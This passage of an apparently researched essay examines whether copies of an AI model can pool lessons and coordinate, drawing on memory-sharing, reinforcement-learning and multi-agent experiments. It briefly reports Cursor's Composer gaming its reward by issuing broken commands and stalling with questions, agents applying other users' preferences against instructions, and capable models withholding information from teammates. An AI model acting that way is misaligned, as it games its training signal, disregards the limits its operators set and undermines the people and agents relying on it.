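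The other part, called continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights to the network. In ordinary training the weights are random only at the start, and Sutton argues that the variety this provides eventually runs out and the network loses its ability to learn. The new units restore that variety.

Experiments on existing models partly support the idea of limiting which weights training can change. Wang, Gupta and colleagues taught a model 100 short passages in sequence. With a standard method, it correctly answered 1.3 percent of the questions about earlier passages. When it learned to choose which of its layers to update, it answered 20.5 percent correctly. Always updating the last ten layers did almost as well, at 20.1 percent. But the same model had answered 28.2 percent of such questions correctly before it read any of the passages, so even the best of these methods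 lowered its score.

O'Neill and colleagues tried something similar by pushing each new fact's weight changes in different directions from the earlier ones. This reduced the overlap between changes, which was already small. The model scored 46.7 percent on questions that required earlier facts, compared with 44.4 percent without the restriction, a difference too small to mean much. Keeping lessons apart in the weights may therefore not be enough if the model still relies on the latest one when it answers.

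Neither result tests Sutton and Javed's proposal, because according to Javed their methods can't simply be applied to a finished model. A developer would have to train a new one from scratch so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else. That would cost as much as any other large training run, though later updates could be cheap. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts in the next couple of years, and the interview includes no results for a large language model.

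If the cure worked, a firm could teach its model from a single stream of experience and wouldn't have to keep old logs. But it wouldn't automatically get one model that combined everything its copies had learned. Javed wants users to be able to teach their own version of a model without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. A thousand such versions would each retain what they learned from their own work, but the firm would still have to merge them or train one model on all their experience.

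## Do lessons from one workplace help in another?

A firm that could teach one model everything its copies learned would still have to choose which lessons to teach it. "The stockroom key hangs behind the door" is useful in one building but misleading elsewhere. Firms face the same choice when they try to spread good practice among people, and studies of stores and factories show that lessons often do not carry over even between similar sites. In recent AI experiments, lessons from other users raised an agent's success by a few points when it had no relevant experience, but did not raise it when the agent had plenty.

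### Stores, shifts and products

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania every week for a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of one corporation but had 10 owners. Costs fell as the stores gained experience. A store also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners.

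The stores sold much the same product under the same brand, so a trick that worked for one owner would probably have worked for another. The more likely obstacle was a lack of contact between owners. If one of an owner's three stores finds a faster way to prepare dough, the owner will tell the other two but has no reason to tell a competitor. This explanation is only plausible, because the study traced where the learning spread but not how.

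Egelman and colleagues found that knowledge in one factory carried over from one generation of a product family to the next, but they found no significant transfer to the plant's other products. Productivity also fell when the plant had to customize heavily for individual buyers. Workers in the same plant can easily talk to each other, so the lessons probably didn't apply to the other products. A memory store shared by all copies of an AI would help the pizza stores much more than this factory.

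Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, studied a plant that went from one shift to two. They set out to estimate how much knowledge carried over into the two-shift period, and how much the shifts then learned from each other. Because both shifts use the same machines, the design helps show where the knowledge is held. If everything the first shift had learned were built into the machines, the second shift would start out as productive as the first.

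An AI firm could run the same test on its copies, with the weights in place of the machines. It would start a new copy with the same weights as an experienced one, but none of its context or notes, and give both the same work. Any difference in their results would come from what the experienced copy had learned on the job.

### Why good practice is sticky

Gabriel Szulanski often found that one unit of a company performed twice as well as a comparable unit, and sometimes ten times as well. Even companies as capable as General Motors and IBM had struggled to copy the better unit's methods, though doing so should bring quick gains. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), Szulanski examined 122 such attempts in eight companies. "Stickiness" is his word for the difficulty of moving knowledge within a firm.

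He measured stickiness by how often problems forced people to improvise at each of four stages: deciding on the transfer, putting the practice in place, getting it to work, and making it routine. He didn't use cost, because nobody knows what a transfer would have cost if it had gone smoothly. His measure reflects how difficult a transfer seemed to the people involved, which may differ from how difficult it was.

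Szulanski found that motivation, the usual explanation for failed transfers, mattered less than other barriers. Motivation is the problem when one unit guards its secrets or another refuses ideas it didn't invent. Often, though, the receiving unit lacked the background to recognize and use the new knowledge, which he calls a lack of absorptive capacity. Relations between the units could also be difficult, which matters because tacit knowledge may take many conversations to pass on. And sometimes nobody knew exactly why the practice worked, which he calls causal ambiguity.

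The table lists the nine barriers Szulanski considered and whether each would remain between copies of one model. The second column is an inference from how copies work, since he studied only people.

| Barrier between units of a firm | Would it remain between copies of one model? |
|---|---|
| The source won't share | No, because the firm holds every copy's records |
| The recipient doesn't want the practice | Mostly no |
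| The recipient lacks the background to use it | Mostly no, because all the copies have had the same training |
| The two units get on badly | No, because loading a file takes no relationship |
| The recipient lets the practice lapse | Partly, because an agent may not look up a stored lesson |
| The organization discourages transfers | Partly, because someone must still allow and pay for them |
| The recipient doubts the source | Partly, because a copy can record a false lesson |
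| The practice has no record of success | Yes, until other copies have tried it |
| Nobody knows exactly why it works | Yes, unless the new workplace is much like the old one |

Copying therefore removes motivation problems almost completely, but these weren't the main barrier in Szulanski's companies. It also removes much of the difficulty caused by low absorptive capacity and difficult relationships, which were major barriers. It helps least with causal ambiguity.

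Szulanski attributes causal ambiguity to tacit skill, which a firm can copy without understanding it, and to features of the new setting that nobody has noticed or understood. An AI supervisor at a bank branch might learn when to move staff between counters, and a copy sent to a second branch would have the same sense of timing. But if that timing suits a lunchtime rush and the second branch is busiest when it opens, the copy will move people at the wrong time, and it may not know why its method has stopped working.

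The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy most needs is scattered among individuals and bound to particular times and places. In *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier*, Upadhyaya gives the example of a factory foreman who knows how to keep the machines on one floor running, and argues that AI agents can now acquire such knowledge by working in one place for a long time. The essay describes commercial products and offers no measurements. But if it is right, a firm could copy an AI foreman's knowledge to a second factory for almost nothing and find much of it useless there.

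### Sharing procedures but not preferences

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a memory system for groups of people who each have their own AI agent. ShareMem puts procedures, such as the steps for booking a table on a certain website, in a pool that every agent can search, but keeps each user's preferences, such as how a programmer likes to name variables, in that user's own store. A shared procedure may specify which preference to look up, but the agent can look only in its own user's store.

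In the first test, agents had to choose the right button or field, and the right action, at each step of 252 tasks on recorded web pages. The researchers divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that each user's new tasks were on sites that user had never worked on, but at least one other user had. The table shows the percentage of steps each model got right.

| Model | No memory | User's own procedures | Own and shared procedures | Gain from sharing, in points |
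|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 36.8 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 32.2 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.1 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 2.4 |

Sharing helped every model, but a user's own procedures helped more, by 6 to 8 points, even though they came from other websites. Some of what an agent learns about one site evidently applies to most sites.

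This division of tasks favored sharing the most, so the researchers also tried others. When users had their own experience of about half the sites they needed, the average gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When they had experience of nearly all of them, sharing lowered the score by 0.1 points, effectively no change. Pooled lessons made up for experience a user lacked but didn't improve an experienced user's agent.

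The quality of the lessons mattered too. The procedures in the main test came from human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, the score with sharing fell by 5.9 points, while the score with only a user's own procedures fell by 1.5. This 4.4-point difference is at least as large as any gain from sharing in the table. A real firm would mostly have to pool its agents' own attempts, so it might gain much less than the table suggests.

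Agents benefited from sharing procedures across users, but not from sharing preferences. In a test with 56 simulated users who wanted help with deliveries, shopping and travel, access to the user's own preferences raised Qwen's average success rate from 7 to 27 percent. Adding shared procedures to a user's own memory raised the four models' rates by another 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. When agents could also see other users' preferences, clearly labeled as someone else's, all four models had lower average success than with shared procedures alone. In a coding test, three of the four did worse than agents that had only their own user's preferences and no procedures, though one did only slightly worse.

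An audit of failed tasks found that agents applied other people's preferences even though the labels named the owner and the instructions forbade it. Ranking the notes only by similarity to the task made matters worse. On average, fewer than two of the ten preferences an agent then received belonged to its own user.

A larger pool of shared lessons wasn't better either. In the coding test, the researchers compared ShareMem, which revises and combines its lessons, with a version that only added new ones. On one set of conversations, the add-only version collected 493 shared entries and scored 68.6 out of 100, while ShareMem ended up with one shared entry and scored 71.7. Agents in both versions could also draw on their own users' lessons, so the single shared entry doesn't account for ShareMem's whole score.

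### The same chores in a different house

While ShareMem's users differed in what they wanted, the agents in *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) differed in their surroundings. The main benchmark, ALFWorld, is a set of simulated homes described in text, where an agent does chores such as putting a clean cloth on a countertop. Four agents gathered experience separately, and each kept a local memory of it. Software then rewrote some of their lessons in general terms and put them in a global memory. For example, the location of a particular kettle stayed local, while "fill it, then heat it" could become global.

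The researchers then tested the agents in homes with layouts they hadn't seen. Agents completed 89.6 percent of the chores with only local memory, 97.1 percent with only global memory, and 97.9 percent with both. In familiar layouts, adding local memory to global memory raised the rate from 96.1 to 97.4 percent. Local memory added about one point in both cases, so most of the useful lessons in this benchmark were general.

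That is encouraging for pooling, but the new homes differed mainly in where things were. In every home, a dirty cloth needs washing before it goes on the counter. Two real offices may handle the same invoice by different rules, and ALFWorld has no such differences between homes.

MemCo also has an explicit rule for deciding when a lesson has enough support. The software counts the episodes that support a lesson and those that contradict it. It then calculates the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true success rate that allows for luck in small samples. A lesson becomes global if this bound is at least 0.35. With s supporting episodes and no contradictions, the bound at the researchers' settings is

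W = s / (s + 2.7)

A lesson with one success and no failures scores 0.27 and stays local, while one with two successes and no failures scores 0.43 and becomes global. After one failure, a lesson needs three successes to become global, because two out of three score only 0.25, while three out of four score 0.36, which is just enough. Compared with using the plain success rate and the same threshold, this rule cut the global memory from 736 lessons to 426 and improved accuracy by 1.4 points in new layouts and 2.3 in familiar ones.

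The rule is a sensible guard against flukes, but it counts episodes regardless of where they took place, so an agent's two successes in the same kitchen can be enough to establish a lesson. For a firm, one success in each of five branches is better evidence that a lesson will work in other branches than ten successes in a single branch.

How agents use lessons matters as much as which lessons they have. MemCo chooses lessons that fit the current state of the task and drops any that conflict with it. When the researchers instead gave agents exactly five local and five global lessons at every step, accuracy fell by 10.7 points in familiar layouts and 16.1 in new ones.

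Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, found that memory can make an AI agent perform worse. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna on GAIA, a set of 301 questions that require several steps of reasoning and the use of software tools. It answered 48.2 percent correctly with no memory. With five existing memory systems, it scored between 41.9 and 47.5 percent. With XferAgent, which combines an agent's own lessons with shared ones, it scored 52.2 percent, or 12 more correct answers than with no memory.

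The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what had helped. With only its own lessons, the agent scored 46.8 percent, below its score with no memory. With only shared lessons, it scored 50.8 percent. When the system ignored whether a lesson had helped on earlier tasks, the score fell to 48.2 percent, the same as with no memory, so the entire gain depended on keeping track of which lessons worked. However, each of these differences amounts to between a few and a dozen questions, and a repeat of the test could easily change them.

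### One lesson from 400 million requests a day

The clearest commercial success for pooling lessons is Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train Tab on users' reactions.

They explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

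0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher reward by making a suggestion when p is above 25 percent and showing nothing when p is below that. The real reward also depends on factors such as the size of the edit.

This kind of training works only on suggestions that the current model has made, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. In 2025 each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests at more than 400 million a day. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mainly learned when to show nothing.

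Pooling suits Tab unusually well. Every user gives the same kind of feedback on the same kind of task within seconds, and a suggestion that annoys one programmer will probably annoy another. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds that no such product has yet learned different things for different users. Most jobs would require that. An employee has to learn how one organization's parts fit together and what usually goes wrong there, and each lesson may come up only a few times a year.

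Cursor has since moved part of the way toward such jobs. Its Composer model is an agent that edits files and runs commands, so its work varies much more than Tab's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 percent. These gains are much smaller than Tab's, though the measures differ. Even with that much data, the team found the signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress.

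Composer also learned some bad habits from the pool. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, and the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. Among human workers, a bad habit spreads from person to person, whereas a model's bad habit reaches every user with the next release. However, a central team has a better chance of noticing the habit and can fix it for everyone at once.

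Cursor does more to improve its models than train them on users' reactions. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits that version's progress to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. The company was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, whose programming habits differ from the average. Each version would then get far less feedback, and Cursor would have to serve several sets of weights instead of one.

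Patel doesn't think the shortage of data is permanent. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI for a week and then give a thumbs up, and training would add what the AI had learned to a model that everyone uses. This would require training methods that need far fewer examples than Cursor's do, and some way to keep one company's habits from spreading to everyone else.

### When to pool a lesson

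These results suggest a test that a firm could apply to each lesson before sharing it.

1. Remove the names, places and personal preferences. If nothing useful is left, keep the lesson local.
2. Try what is left in several other workplaces, and compare the results with those of copies that don't have it. If it helps nearly everywhere, pool it.
3. If it helps in some workplaces and not in others, look for a difference between them that a copy can check before it acts. Share the lesson with that condition attached.
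4. If nobody can find such a difference, keep using the lesson where it works, and offer it elsewhere only as something to try.

| Lesson | Result of the test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is on the second shelf | Nothing useful is left without the place | Keep it local |
| Fill a kettle before heating it | Helps everywhere | Pool it |
| Invoices over $10,000 need a second signature | Right only in offices with that rule | Share it with the condition |
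| Moving two clerks at 11:30 shortens the queue | Works in one branch, and nobody knows why | Keep it there and try it elsewhere |

The second step takes more work. Szulanski's companies had to persuade a new unit to adopt a practice before they could find out whether it worked there. An AI firm can have copies in twenty branches try the practice for a week while copies in twenty others carry on as before. This is probably the biggest advantage of copying for moving lessons between workplaces, because it lets the firm test whether a practice fits a new workplace, which copying alone doesn't reveal. Such trials work only where results come quickly and someone records them, conditions that also made Tab easy to train.

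Until the results are in, a copy needs some way to weigh other copies' experience against its own. XferAgent has a simple formula for this:

score = (z + κ × m) / (n + κ)

Here n is how many times the agent has used a lesson, z is the total score it earned on those tasks, and m is the lesson's average score among other agents. The others' experience counts as much as κ of the agent's own trials. Suppose κ is 5, a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and the lesson has worked for others 80 percent of the time. A copy that has never used the lesson starts with a score of 0.80. If its first two attempts fail, the score drops to 4/7, or 0.57. If it has succeeded 4 times in 20, the score is 8/25, or 0.32, and depends mostly on its own experience. The right κ depends on how much the workplaces differ. It should be large for homes in which everyone washes a cloth the same way, and small for offices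 with their own rules.

Where the firm stores a lesson also matters. A lesson that holds everywhere and comes up constantly, like Tab's, can go into the shared weights. Lessons that hold only under some conditions are riskier to put there, because updates from offices with opposite rules can cancel out unless the training teaches the model to tell the offices apart. Notes can hold both rules, each with the condition where it applies.

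But a written condition protects a copy only if the copy obeys it, and the agents in Hu and colleagues' audit used other people's preferences despite clear labels. ShareMem avoids the problem by giving an agent no access to other users' preferences. A firm could do the same with house rules by having its software check which office a copy is working for and load only that office's rules. That works for any condition that software can check, such as the client, the country or the date, but not for one that a copy has to judge for itself, such as whether a customer is likely to complain.

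## Do copies of one model work together without miscommunication?

Even if every copy has the right lessons, a firm's copies still have to divide up jobs and fit the parts together. In experiments, copies of 2026 models often miscommunicated when doing this, although Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" between copies of one model. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 given two clashing programming requests satisfied both 62 percent of the time, but when two copies received one request each, their combined work satisfied both only 16 percent of the time.

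### What copies have in common

People in a firm hinder each other's work because they use words differently, know different things, and want different things. Copying a model deals well with only one of these problems.

In Simon's example, designers and manufacturing engineers misunderstood each other because they had learned different trades. Copies of one model had the same training, so a term like "tolerance" or "finished" starts out meaning the same to all of them. This advantage may weaken if the firm fine-tunes some copies into specialists, because their internal representations of the same text can diverge.

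Copying does much less to reduce differences in information, because each copy has its own context. If two copies are preparing parts of a bid and one reads an email from the client changing the deadline, the other will plan for the old date until somebody tells it, as a human colleague would.

A copy's goals also come partly from its context. A firm might tell one copy to win orders by promising fast delivery and another to keep factory overtime low. The two would then work against each other, as sales and production departments do, even though neither has a career or bonus at stake. Pathways AI calls a group of agents "multi-principal" when several people instruct it, and notes that their instructions may conflict.

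Giving every agent the same goal doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight language models, instructing all the agents to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information from the other agents although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, so they didn't lack the ability to cooperate. These are older models, but the test shows that agents can fail to cooperate even when they share a model and an instruction.

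### Two copies and one program

The cleanest test of the information problem comes from Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They gave two agents separate requests for changes to the same program, as two programmers in a company might receive. In some pairs the requests clashed. One might be to ignore capital letters when sorting a list, and the other to add an option to sort in reverse. Both agents rewrite the same line, and neither version does both jobs, though a single line could. In other pairs the two changes had to fit together. If one agent wrote a function that returned a list, the other had to write code that expected a list.

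The researchers combined the two agents' work in three ways and counted a success if any result passed the tests for both requests. The table shows the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 clashing pairs and 35 pairs that had to fit together.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two copies at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
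| Two copies at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two copies at once, with the best of the message systems | 32% | 77% |
| Two copies at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two copies in turn, the second starting from the first's code | 54% | 77% |

Splitting the clashing requests between two copies lowered the success rate by 46 percentage points. Showing each copy the other's request and telling the two to solve both together recovered 40 of those points. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information, since the copies had the same skill and vocabulary in every condition. Six other combinations of models and software showed the same pattern, with the average success rate on clashing requests falling from 60 to 19 percent.

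The copies could tell each other about their requests, and mostly did. Of the conversations about clashing requests, 88 percent dealt with the right piece of code and 59 percent reached a concrete agreement. But the copies left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21 to 23 percent before making their first change. Some pairs that agreed on a correct design still failed because one copy renamed variables, or because each left combining the code to the other.

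Working in turns avoided much of this, but when requests clashed, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23 percent of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. Their records suggest that an agent often mistook an edit labeled as another agent's for a failed attempt at its own task, whereas without the history it sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it. Taking turns also gives up the speed that makes many copies attractive, because a hundredth agent would have to wait for 99 others.

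Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs of requests that needed coordination, so their figures don't show how often such trouble arises in ordinary work.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with somewhat older models on 652 pairs of features. Two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The software put each message straight into the other agent's context, so agents didn't have to remember to check for messages. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed which values their code should use.

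The researchers also read 50 failed attempts and sorted them by cause. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it weren't. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a question unanswered. So even when a message is clear, the receiver may not change its plans.

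On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is likely if each additional agent brings another feature that has to work. But if agents succeeded independently, a 68.6 percent success rate for pairs would mean that each agent succeeded about 83 percent of the time. Four agents would then all succeed about 47 percent of the time, well above the observed 30.0 percent.

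These failures match a 2025 finding by Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams into 14 types and traced most of them to poor specifications and coordination rather than weak models, according to *ToMAS* (2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their prediction that better models alone would not be enough. The results with Claude Opus 4.8 support this prediction, since the model could do the work alone.

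### Work that divides and work that doesn't

How much a team gains or loses depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less.

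| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team, from worst to best kind |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Working at a command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations, and none needed the others' results to start. A coordinator then combined the three reports.

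Crafting in Minecraft doesn't divide like this because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. Teams split this work among different agents. One looked up the recipe, which takes only a moment, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Their messages used computing that a single agent would have put into the task.

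The fixed budget makes this a strict test of coordination but a poor model of an AI firm, which would add copies to spend more computing on a job. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) let the cost rise in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. In each of 200 tasks, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch after experimenting with a working version whose code they couldn't see. A lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol handed parts of the job to other copies of the same model. These teams did better than one agent but cost three to seven times as much.

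Most of the gain came from exploration. When the lead used its workers only to explore the program's behavior and plan, then wrote and tested the code itself, the team did as well as one that shared out every stage, at half the cost. Workers can test different features of a program separately and report what they find. Writing the code was harder to share. Beyond four workers, adding writers gave the lead more separate files to fit together but did not improve the result.

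A second set of tasks showed that code isn't always hard to divide. The agents received a skeleton of the program, with the files laid out and the functions named, and the lead gained most by sharing out the writing. The skeleton specified how the parts would fit together, whereas the two copies in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment had to work that out for themselves.

The leads also made mistakes that a human manager would recognize. When a lead could keep working while its workers were busy, it often acted on partial results or finished the job before they had reported. These leads scored about 6 points lower than leads that had to wait. Detailed instructions to collect every report before acting closed the gap.

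### A thousand copies without a manager

Much larger groups can work if the copies keep seeing each other's results. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol on a few of the hardest rebuilding tasks of the same kind, with six hours for each task. The copies had the same instructions apart from an identification number, and none was in charge. Each one repeatedly checked the state of the project, claimed a piece of work in a shared log, did it, tested it and merged it into the common program.

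On average, the finished programs passed 19.3 percent of tests with one agent, 20.7 percent with eight, 26.5 percent with 32 and 28.8 percent with 128. On the task of rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 55.1 percent with 1,024.

Differences between the experiments probably explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Khatua and colleagues found. Their agents worked on separate versions of the program and combined them only at the end, when one mismatch could fail the whole task. Zhan and colleagues' agents merged their work continuously, so a copy that ran into a conflict had to resolve it while there was still time. A program that passed only some of the tests still earned credit. The copies also didn't need to promise each other much, because each could look at what the others had done. The deadline favored large groups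 too, since a single agent may run out of time.

The copies behaved differently from one another. With 128 agents, some began to choose reviewers who had worked on related code before. With 1,024, several specialized in merging other agents' work. While rebuilding the programming language PHP, several agents approved a change before another found a case in which it failed, and its author then fixed it. The agent that found the fault had the same weights as those that missed it but a different context. So the separate contexts that cause misunderstandings also let one copy notice what others have overlooked, at least when the mistake isn't one they would all make.

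### Sending internal states instead of text

Patel proposes that copies avoid miscommunication by exchanging latent representations. One copy could send another the intermediate results it calculates for each token as it reads, and the receiver could load them and continue as if it had read the text itself. The sender wouldn't have to summarize the text, and the receiver wouldn't have to process it again.

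This works directly only between matching models, and copies with identical weights match perfectly. The receiving model takes a certain number of values in a certain order, and training determines what each value means. Another company's model may have a different number of layers, and even if the sizes matched, its values would mean something else. Specialists fine-tuned from one model still have values in the same places, but Cao and colleagues found in merging experiments that the specialists' representations of the same text can be far apart. A firm could train a translator between two models, but the translator's accuracy would limit the exchange.

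As with gradients, the data identical copies exchange in this way carries no more information than the text it was computed from, and it takes up far more space. Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B. At that size, a copy would have to send 3.2 gigabytes to share what it computed from a 10,000-token log, while the log itself fits into about 20 kilobytes.

This method also doesn't make more room in the receiver's context. If each of 1,000 copies had 50,000 tokens of experience to share, the total would be 50 million tokens, 50 times what a million-token context can hold. Someone would still have to choose what each copy needs to know, and might leave out an important detail.

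The experiment with clashing requests gives a rough idea of how much a perfect exchange could help. Two copies that each had both requests succeeded 56 percent of the time, close to the 62 percent of a single copy. But each read the other's request as ordinary text, which the copies that did worse could also have sent each other. Exchanging internal states would have helped those copies only if they did it early enough and acted on what they received.

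The more likely gain from sharing internal states is in speed and cost. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents communicating in text took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. They mention sharing internal states as an emerging approach that might remove this bottleneck and change the results, but they did not test it.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

AI agents working together have solved a famous problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether the speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, a system of agents running an internal OpenAI model proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at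 once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The researchers had divided the agents into groups that could communicate only internally, and encouraged a variety of approaches. The official problem has four versions, two asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and two for a proof that they can break down, and different groups worked on different versions. Later the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and gave them to the others. They also moved agents over from other problems and gave them a proof, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours, that a similar breakdown can happen in a fluid without viscosity.

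The problem suited so many copies partly because its statement is short. Every agent could have the whole goal in its context, and none had to discover another agent's unstated wishes. A search for a proof also tolerates failure, because one successful approach is enough and the others can stop, whereas one agent's bad change to a shared program can break everyone's work.

Mathematical results are also easy to hand over. A lemma, or intermediate result, comes with its exact assumptions and conclusion, so an agent can use it without knowing how another agent found it. The two programmers' agents had nothing this precise to hand over. Even when Mediratta and colleagues let each agent check its work against the tests for its own request, the combined program satisfied clashing requests only 38 percent of the time, because neither set of tests covered how the parts fit together. Lean checks the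 whole proof, including the places where one agent's work depends on another's.

Few jobs in a firm have all these advantages. No program can check a marketing plan line by line, and a company can't try 100 ways of handling a customer's complaint and keep only the best.

People did more to help the agents than divide the work. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the great open problems, which suggested that solutions were within reach. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already seen a way the equations might break, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been developing their approach with Anthropic's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was released.

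It's also hard to tell how much the agents gained from communicating. While working on Navier–Stokes, they wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. On average, each of the 10,000 agents sent about three messages an hour over 88 hours. The agents evidently did most of their work between messages, but a few well-timed messages may have helped a great deal. Measuring the gain would require a comparison with 10,000 agents that searched separately, which OpenAI has not published.

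## Do a million copies learn a million times as much?

For many purposes, a million copies of one model would learn little more than a hundred, because they tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. When nine leading models voted on the same questions, their combined votes were worth about two independent ones. Copies are far more useful when searching for a rare solution that somebody can check, since only one of them has to find it.

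A million times as much experience would not make a firm a million times better at its work. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings. On a learning curve where each doubling cuts unit cost by 20 percent, 20 doublings would lower unit cost to about 1.2 percent of its starting level, if the curve held that far. That would be a very large gain, but it assumes that no copy's experience repeats another's.

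### An organization that learns from its members

The standard account of why a firm needs variety is a simulation by March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March distinguishes exploitation, which means refining what a firm already does, from exploration, which means trying things whose value nobody knows yet. The simulation works as follows:

1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. One might be whether customers prefer morning deliveries.
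2. Each of 50 members starts with random beliefs about these facts, where 0 means no opinion. The organization has a "code", the official beliefs in its rules and training, which starts at 0 on everything.
3. Members learn from the code. In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on a fact adopts the code's belief with probability p₁.
4. The code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber the rest of this group by k, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. With p₂ at 0.5 and a margin of three, the chance is 87.5 percent.

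Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. Members improve by copying the code, and the code improves by copying the better members, including their false beliefs. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong.

March found that the organization knew more in the end when its members learned from the code slowly. A member usually gains by adopting the code at once, because the code is closer to the truth than the average member. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If everyone adopts it within a few periods, a correct minority belief may disappear before the code learns it. The best results came from a code that learned quickly and members who learned slowly.

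For the same reason, moderate turnover helped when members learned quickly. New recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some were right where the code was wrong. When members learned slowly, the organization already had enough variety, and turnover only reduced what it knew.

Turnover mattered most in a changing world. March gave each of the 30 facts a 2 percent chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code improved and then declined until it was no better than chance, because by then everyone agreed and nobody noticed the changes. When each member had a 10 percent chance of being replaced in each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge.

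If all 50 members were copies of one AI model, they would start with the same beliefs. The code would adopt those beliefs, mistakes included, and then have nothing more to learn from the members, so a million members would do no better than one. Real copies are in a better position because they see the results of their work, and those results differ from copy to copy. Whether the copies stay different long enough for this to be useful depends on how the firm shares what they learn.

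### When everyone copies the best solution

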